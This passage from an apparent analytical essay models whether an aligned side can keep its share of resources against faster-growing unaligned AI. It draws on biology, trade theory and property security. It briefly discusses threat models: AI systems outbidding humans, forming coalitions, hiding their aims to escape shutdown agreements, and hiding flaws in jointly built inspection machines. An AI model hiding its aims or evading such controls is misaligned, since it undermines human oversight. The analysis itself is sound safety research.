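Everything so far assumes that owners can keep what they own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that really secure property would let people opt out of the race to build AI. They could live on their own land and resources and take as long as they liked to understand the technology. He thought perhaps a third of the danger would remain, because most people want to be richer next year and would use AI early even if no rival forced them to.

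As things stand, he thought, people cannot just opt out, because someone might attack them and faster countries will claim more of the resources that nobody owns yet. Owning shares partly solves the second problem. If people own part of the company that settles a new asteroid, they own part of the asteroid, as long as the company still honours their claim after it gets there.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ownership would become less secure as people became less useful. About 60% of American output currently goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments also need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to respect citizens' interests. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by machines would have much less reason to do so. Many governments in the past seized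 property even though they still needed people to work for them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because suppliers stop serving such a small market. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if those who control the growing part of the economy use their wealth to change the law.

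Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that ordinary people might keep enough of that ability to demand a say. Kulveit replies that a biological weapon threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to remove that danger. His reply is persuasive for a state that has already automated its army and administration, but less so for the years before that, when people could still write protections into law and into the design of the machines that enforce it.

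AI systems might have their own reasons to defend property. Mowshowitz mentions Guive Assadi's proposal to let them own property, which would give them a stake in the legal system. They might then fear that taking people's property would put their own at risk. Mowshowitz doubts this restraint would last, because groups in power have often taken a weaker group's wealth while continuing to respect one another's.

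Even a small risk of having property seized adds up. If people face a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything they own, they have an 80% chance of keeping it through 44 doublings of the economy if each doubling takes one year, but less than a 1% chance if each takes 23 years. Rapid growth would shorten the period of danger, though it might also raise the yearly risk by making people unnecessary sooner.

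## When the gap depends on each side's share

Most of the calculations so far gave the unaligned side the same growth advantage whether it held 1% of the world's resources or 99%. That advantage may change as the unaligned side grows. A small unaligned side can pick the few businesses where its methods help most, but a larger one has to enter businesses where they help less, so the gap could close before the aligned side has lost everything. The aligned side's power also depends on its share, because a large majority can pass and enforce laws that hold a rival back, while a small minority cannot.

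### A gap that closes as the rival grows

Biologists speak of negative frequency dependence when a type does better the rarer it is. In the simplest version for two sides, the growth gap falls in a straight line as the unaligned side's share, 1 − *x*, rises:

*s*(*x*) = *s*₀ − *b*(1 − *x*).

Here *s*₀ is the unaligned side's advantage when it holds almost nothing, and *b* measures how quickly that advantage shrinks as the unaligned side's share grows. Suppose *s*₀ is 2 percentage points a year and *b* is 5. The gap is then almost 2 points when the aligned side holds 99% of resources, 1 point when it holds 80%, and zero when it holds 60%. Below 60% the gap is negative, so the aligned side grows faster than the unaligned side.

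The balance at 60% is stable because the share moves back toward it from either side. If the aligned share rises to 70%, the unaligned side grows half a percentage point a year faster, and the aligned share falls. If the aligned share drops to 50%, the aligned side grows faster by the same amount, and its share recovers. Near the balance, the distance from 60% shrinks by a fraction *b* *x*(1 − *x*), or 1.2%, each year, so it halves in about 58 years.

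An aligned side that starts with 99% of resources falls to 90% after 134 years and to 70% after 272, then drifts towards 60%. If the gap had stayed at 2 points, the aligned side would have lost its majority after 230 years.

The balance is at *x* = 1 − *s*₀/*b*. The table shows it for other values of *b* when *s*₀ is 2 points.

| How quickly the advantage shrinks (*b*) | Where the aligned share settles |
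|---|---|
| 1 point | Falls towards zero |
| 3 points | 33% |
| 4 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 60% |
| 20 points | 90% |

If *b* is smaller than *s*₀, the unaligned side still grows faster when it holds nearly all resources, so no balance exists. With *b* at 1 point, the gap narrows from 2 points to 1 but never closes, and a 99% majority lasts 250 years instead of 230. When a stable balance does exist, it preserves the majority only if *b* is more than twice *s*₀.

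### Hawks, doves and the test of rarity

In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith used a simple game to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. Two animals meet over a resource worth *V*. A hawk fights until one of them is injured, at a cost of *C*. A dove retreats from hawks and shares with other doves. Hawks win half their fights with each other, so they average (*V* − *C*)/2 from them. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of *V*, and two doves get *V*/2 each. If a fraction *p* of the animals are hawks, the average hawk does better than the average dove by

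(*V* − *pC*)/2.

If the resource *V* adds 4 points of growth and an injury *C* subtracts 10, this advantage is 2 − 5*p*, the same as in the earlier example with hawks as the unaligned side. The hawks' share settles at *V*/*C*, or 40% of the population. If an injury subtracts less growth than the resource adds, hawks take over the whole population.

This balance exists only because hawks hurt one another. An unaligned side made up of many quarrelling AI systems might limit itself in the same way. But if those systems merged into a single coalition, as Christiano feared they might, they would stop fighting each other and the limit would disappear. Growth is also slower at this balance than it would be without hawks. Both types gain 1.2 points of growth in this example, while a population of doves alone would gain 2.

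Biologists test whether two types can coexist by checking whether each can increase when it is rare and the other is common. In the linear model, the unaligned side passes this test if *s*₀ is positive, and the aligned side passes if *b* is larger than *s*₀.

The ecologist Peter Chesson described the same condition by comparing two kinds of difference. Fitness differences favour one type whatever its share. Niche differences, such as eating different foods, make each type compete more with its own kind than with the other. Two types coexist only if their niche differences outweigh their fitness differences. In the linear model, the fitness difference is the gap at equal shares, *s*₀ − *b*/2, and the niche difference is *b*/2. With *s*₀ at 2 points and *b* at 5, these are −0.5 and 2.5, so both sides survive.

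Chesson also measured how much two niches overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. A type that is 90% as fit as its competitor survives only if the overlap is below 0.9. So the aligned side could survive a large efficiency penalty if it did quite different things from its rival, but even a small penalty would eliminate it if both did exactly the same things.

### Two kinds of bacteria in one flask

Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* produced a balance of this kind by accident. About 6,000 generations in, one of the twelve populations split into two types, named L and S for their large and small colonies. Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, explain how the two types coexist. L grows faster on glucose, the sugar the researchers supply. S is better at surviving after the glucose runs out and at feeding on acetate, a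 waste product the bacteria release while they consume glucose.

In laboratory mixtures of bacteria from generation 6,500, S made up between 15% and 21% of the population at equilibrium. Both types still survive in the experiment, which has run for more than 70,000 generations. Nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, even though they shared a single flask and one kind of food.

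A weaker competitor can avoid extinction by feeding on its rival's waste. *Tests of Ecological Mechanisms Promoting the Stable Coexistence of Two Bacterial Genotypes* describes another pair of *E. coli* types, one of which competed better for glucose. The weaker competitor had some advantages, but they were too small to explain how easily it spread when rare. It could also grow after the glucose was gone, but only if the stronger competitor was present, which suggests that it fed on something the other released. An aligned side might likewise survive by doing work that a faster-growing rival creates but does not do itself.

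The balance between two types can shift even while they coexist for a long time. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that the bacterial types L and S kept evolving for more than 14,000 generations without a third type replacing them both. But when researchers competed bacteria from different generations, L could invade S populations from both earlier and later generations, while S could invade only earlier L populations. L had been encroaching on S's niche, and S survived because it kept evolving too. An aligned side that depended on a niche would also have to keep improving, or its rival might learn to fill it.

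Most advantages that shrink as a competitor gains share do not create a stable balance. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* describes competitions between strains carrying one or two useful mutations from the early years of Lenski's experiment. Researchers started each competition with the mutant at about 1%, 20%, 80% and 99% of the population. In about three-quarters of the pairings, the mutant's advantage fell as it became more common. In at least two, the advantage changed sign, which a stable balance requires. In two others, the mutant did better as it became more common.

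Competition for food explains much of the shrinkage. A faster-growing strain that dominates the flask uses up the sugar sooner, leaving less time for its advantage to build up. If a mutant grows 10% faster than its competitor, the sugar lasts about 9% less time once the mutant dominates, and the mutant's advantage per day falls by about the same proportion. This mechanism can never reverse the advantage, because the faster strain stays faster until the sugar runs out. Aligned and unaligned AIs that drew on the same limited supply of sunlight would be in a similar position. The unaligned side's success would end the contest sooner, but the aligned side would not regain its lost share.

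### When the slower side's exports become dearer

Trade can affect countries the way different foods affect bacteria. In *The World Income Distribution* (2002), Acemoglu and Ventura tried to explain why the spread of incomes between countries had been fairly stable since 1960, even though countries differ greatly in saving and productivity. They assumed that each country on its own would follow the AK model, in which such differences compound forever, but they let the countries trade, with each making its own set of products.

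A country that builds up capital faster than others produces more of its own goods. Buyers abroad take the extra goods only at a lower price, so the return on the country's capital falls and its growth slows. The country also spends more on imports, which raises the prices and returns other countries earn. Eventually all countries grow at the same rate. A country that saves less or is less productive ends up poorer than others but does not keep falling further behind.

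In the model, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports is

*p* = (*n*/*y*)^(1/(ε − 1)),

where *n* measures the number of products it makes and *y* is its income relative to the world average. The elasticity ε measures how easily buyers switch to other countries' products. The country's capital then grows at

*i* × *p*^*v* − ρ,

where *i* is its efficiency in making new capital, *v* is the share of its income that comes from exports, and ρ is its people's impatience. If the country grows faster than the world, *y* rises, *p* falls and growth slows. If *g* is world growth, the country's relative income settles at

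*y* = *n* × (*i*/(ρ + *g*))^((ε − 1)/*v*).

Acemoglu and Ventura put ε at 2.6 and *v* at 0.3, which makes the exponent 5.3. If safety requirements reduced a country's efficiency in making new capital by 10%, its income would settle at 57% (0.9^5.3) of what an otherwise identical country earned, a large but one-time loss. If aligned countries all bore this penalty and made 99% of the world's distinct products, their share of world income would settle at 98.3%.

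### How strong the protection is

The protection depends on how much the two sides trade and how different their products are. The table uses the same 10% penalty and an aligned side that makes 99% of all products.

| Ease of switching products (ε) | Exports as a share of income (*v*) | Income of an aligned country relative to an unaligned one | Aligned share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 30% | 57% | 98% |
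| 2.6 | 10% | 19% | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 4% | 81% |
| 20 | 30% | 0.1% | 11% |

Estimates of ε for individual industries mostly lie between 2 and 10. Acemoglu and Ventura estimated it for whole economies, using data from 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. At first they found no relationship between a country's growth and the change in its export prices. But a country can also grow by inventing better products, which raises its export prices and could hide the effect they were looking for.

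To separate the two, the researchers used the growth a country could expect from starting out poor for its level of schooling and health, since such countries tend to accumulate capital faster. Each extra percentage point of this growth went with a fall of about 0.6 points a year in the country's export prices relative to its import prices. Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and the Philippines fit the pattern, with fast predicted growth and falling relative export prices. When the researchers left out five oil exporters, the estimate hardly changed but was no longer significant at the 5% level. They advise caution because the sample is small and such comparisons are hard to interpret.

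The adjustment is also slow. With these numbers, a country closes only about 1.1% of the distance to its final position each year, so it takes about 60 years to get halfway.

Advanced AI could remove the protection altogether. If buyers could not tell one side's products from the other's, a fast-growing side could expand without lowering its prices, and the gap would compound as before. An unaligned AI that could do any human job could probably make almost anything the aligned side makes. Some products, such as live music, would remain distinctive because people made them. But they would protect the aligned side's share only if the unaligned side wanted to buy them.

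The protection also fails if a country's range of products grows in proportion to its income, because the country can then sell more without selling more of each product. An extended version of Acemoglu and Ventura's model shows why this might not happen in an ordinary economy. Every new product needs a worker to run its production, and wages rise in step with income, so the number of products a country can afford to make stays the same. AI that could run production would remove this limit, and an unaligned side could then add new products as fast as it added capital.

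The model also rules out foreign investment. If owners could move capital across borders, they might move it to the more productive side. In some models where companies split production between countries, trade and foreign investment widen the original differences in productivity.

Trade helps the slower side in this model, but a large majority whose growth speeds up with its size can gain by refusing to trade with a small rival. The aligned side would therefore need to know which kind of economy it was in before deciding whether to exclude anyone from trade.

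### Why gains from trade do not secure a share

A side has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than the other side would. People sometimes argue, correctly as far as it goes, that comparative advantage will always leave humans, or less efficient AI, with something useful to do. But this argument doesn't cover how fast each side grows.

Suppose the unaligned side can turn one unit of resources into either 10 machines or 10 batteries, and the aligned side can turn one unit into either 8 machines or 4 batteries. The aligned side is worse at making both, but it has a comparative advantage in machines because it gives up only half a battery for each machine it makes, while the unaligned side gives up a whole one. If a machine trades for three-quarters of a battery, the aligned side can make 8 machines and trade them for 6 batteries instead of making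 4 itself. The unaligned side can make 10 batteries and trade them for 13.3 machines instead of making 10 itself.

Both sides gain from trade, but the effect on their shares depends on which product drives growth. If growth requires machines, trade raises the unaligned side's supply from 10 to 13.3 per unit of resources while the aligned side still gets 8, so the growth gap widens even though neither side would want to stop trading. If growth requires batteries, trade raises the aligned side's supply from 4 to 6 while the unaligned side still gets 10, so the gap narrows.

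A small rival may also get most of the benefit from trade. If the aligned side holds 99% of resources and makes both products, a machine will trade for about half a battery, which is what the aligned side gives up to make one. At that price, the unaligned side can get 20 machines for its 10 batteries, and the aligned side gains almost nothing.

### When a majority can hold its rival back

Size can also give a side an advantage. An aligned majority might tax unaligned AI, deny it chips or forbid it to own certain businesses. If its power to do this grows with its share, the gap becomes

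*s*(*x*) = *s*₀ − *cx*,

where *c* is the amount by which an aligned side with nearly all resources could slow its rival relative to itself. The gap is zero at *x* = *s*₀/*c*, but this is a tipping point and not a stable balance. Above it, the aligned side grows faster, which increases its power to restrain its rival and lets it pull further ahead. Below it, the aligned side loses share and then has less power to stop the loss.

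The table compares this case with the earlier one, using 2 points for *s*₀ and 5 for both *b* and *c*. A negative gap means the aligned side grows faster.

| Aligned share | Gap if the rival's advantage shrinks as it grows | Gap if a large aligned side can restrain its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.95 points | −2.95 points |
| 80% | 1 point | −2 points |
| 60% | 0 | −1 point |
| 40% | −1 point | 0 |
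| 20% | −2 points | 1 point |

The effect of a temporary setback therefore depends on whether the balance is stable or there is a tipping point. If a disaster cuts the aligned share from 60% to 35% when the balance is stable, the share gradually recovers. With a tipping point at 40%, the same loss causes the share to keep falling until almost nothing is left.

An aligned side that starts with a 99% share can delay imposing restraints, but not indefinitely. If the unaligned side grows 2 points faster until the restraints begin, the aligned share takes about 250 years to fall to the 40% tipping point. If the restraints are weaker, with *c* at 2.2 points, the tipping point is 91% and the aligned share falls to it in about 115 years. If *c* is below 2 points, restraints slow the loss but cannot reverse it from any starting share.

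Both effects could operate together. If the unaligned side's advantage shrinks by 5 points as that side grows, and restraint removes up to 1 more point, the aligned share settles at 75% instead of 60%. With up to 2 points of restraint, it rises towards 100%. Fairly weak enforcement could therefore be enough if the unaligned side's own growth already reduced its advantage.

Christiano observes that a majority can stop a minority, which is the extreme case where *c* is very large. If people with 99% of the world's resources agreed to shut down every unaligned AI, those AIs' efficiency would not matter, although the agreement would not stop an AI that had hidden its aims.

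Whether a majority can restrain a rival depends on the rival's weapons as well as its wealth. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery. An unaligned side with comparable weapons might be impossible to restrain at 5% of resources, or even at 1%. The tipping point would then depend on when the rival acquired those weapons, and a majority that waited for its own share to fall noticeably might act too late.

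### What could stop competition from deciding the future

Assadi considers a wider version of this problem, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Yet early farmers were less healthy and worse nourished, and most people would probably not have chosen farming if they could have decided together.

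Three conditions could each prevent such an outcome, though none guarantees it. One is a world government, such as Bostrom's singleton. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did so for a million years would still have lasted for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. An aligned side's restraint would need to last as long as its rival's advantage.

Separate powers could also coordinate without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. They drew lots for their starting places, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. But everyone at Alanya benefited from preventing overfishing, whereas an unaligned side that was gaining share would accept limits only in exchange for something or under threat.

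An agreement also needs a way to check that each side is keeping it. Assadi suggests that signatories could deposit money they would lose if they broke the terms, or that rivals could jointly build machines to enforce them. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it can be to trust a jointly built machine. Entrants wrote harmless-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. AI systems might be better than people at hiding such flaws, though they might also be better at finding them.

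Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. For thousands of years, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farming societies.

If competition will decide the future whenever all three conditions fail, the chance that it does is at least the product of three probabilities: that no world government forms, that strong coordination then fails too, and that defenders then have no strong advantage. Someone who puts each at 70% should put the chance at 34% or more. If the three probabilities are equal, each would have to be about 21% or lower to bring the minimum below 1%. These figures assume that people don't die out or lose control to AI first, and Assadi lowers the estimate to allow for those possibilities.

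### The dangers of control

Preventing harmful competition could require a very intrusive authority. To keep an unaligned rival from growing, it might have to monitor who builds AI, limit the growth of companies and armies, and decide who may settle other planets. It would also have to foresee new threats and prevent the same competition from restarting among its own officials or AI systems. Assadi warns that this may be impossible, or that trying may create serious new risks.

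Such an authority might turn out to be a tyrant or an incompetent bureaucracy instead of the wise one its supporters tend to imagine. Guilds and monopolies have often used rules to keep out newcomers, and a world authority could do the same to any group whose values it disliked. It could also prevent people from learning they were wrong about what they wanted, which would defeat much of the purpose of preserving their influence over the future.

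Enforcement is riskier the longer it has to last. Without any enforcement, a 99% majority would survive a growth gap of 1 percentage point for 460 years. If an enforcement agency has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of this happening at least once in that time is 37%, and enforcement could easily do more harm than it prevents. If growth were so fast that the same majority would last only 66 years, the chance would be about 6%, and strict controls for a limited period would be easier to justify.

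Milder controls could avoid some of the danger. A ban on building AI with particular aims would restrict people less than a ban on all competition, and a tax would still let an unaligned side trade and grow. But milder controls also mean a smaller *c*, so they work only if the aligned side starts with a large enough majority.

### How to tell which case holds

Tracking total shares would not reveal in time whether the gap is constant or shrinks as the aligned side loses share. With a constant gap of 2 points, an aligned side that starts at 99% holds 90% after 120 years. If the gap shrinks as that side's share falls, reaching zero at 60%, it holds 92%. Ordinary year-to-year variation in growth could easily hide a difference that small.

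Researchers could learn more by comparing markets in which unaligned AI already has different shares, much as the biologists started their competitions at four different mixtures. If unaligned AI's advantage is smaller where it is common, the shares may eventually settle at a stable mix. But the comparison would have to include markets where aligned AI is rare, because only seeing it regain share there would show that the advantage can reverse. Researchers would also have to allow for other differences between the markets, such as stricter laws where unaligned AI is rare.

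Anyone measuring the gap would also need to test the two sides directly against each other, because an advantage over one rival can be a poor guide to the advantage over another. This was true of Lenski's bacteria. In several of the competitions run at four different mixtures of two strains, predictions based on how each strain did against a third were off by around 20 percentage points per growth cycle.

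The tests would also have to run long enough. *Beware batch culture* describes a simulation in which one type of bacteria at first lost ground at every starting share from 10% to 90%, but by the end of the feeding cycle had the advantage if it started rare. A trial lasting only a few months could similarly miss a niche that aligned AI would fill later, such as repairing damage that a faster rival had caused.

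Prices would show whether trade was protecting the aligned side through the mechanism in Acemoglu and Ventura's model. The mechanism would be working if unaligned companies had to accept lower prices relative to aligned companies' products as they expanded, but not if they could keep adding new products, or could copy the aligned side's products without lowering their own prices.

The best evidence about restraint would come from enforcement. A majority could hide test systems with known harmful aims among ordinary ones and measure how many its inspectors found. It could also check whether sanctions slowed the growth of companies that broke the rules, and whether governments still imposed them once those companies became important employers or weapons suppliers. If enforcement weakened as the companies grew, the aligned side would have to act well before its share approached the tipping point.
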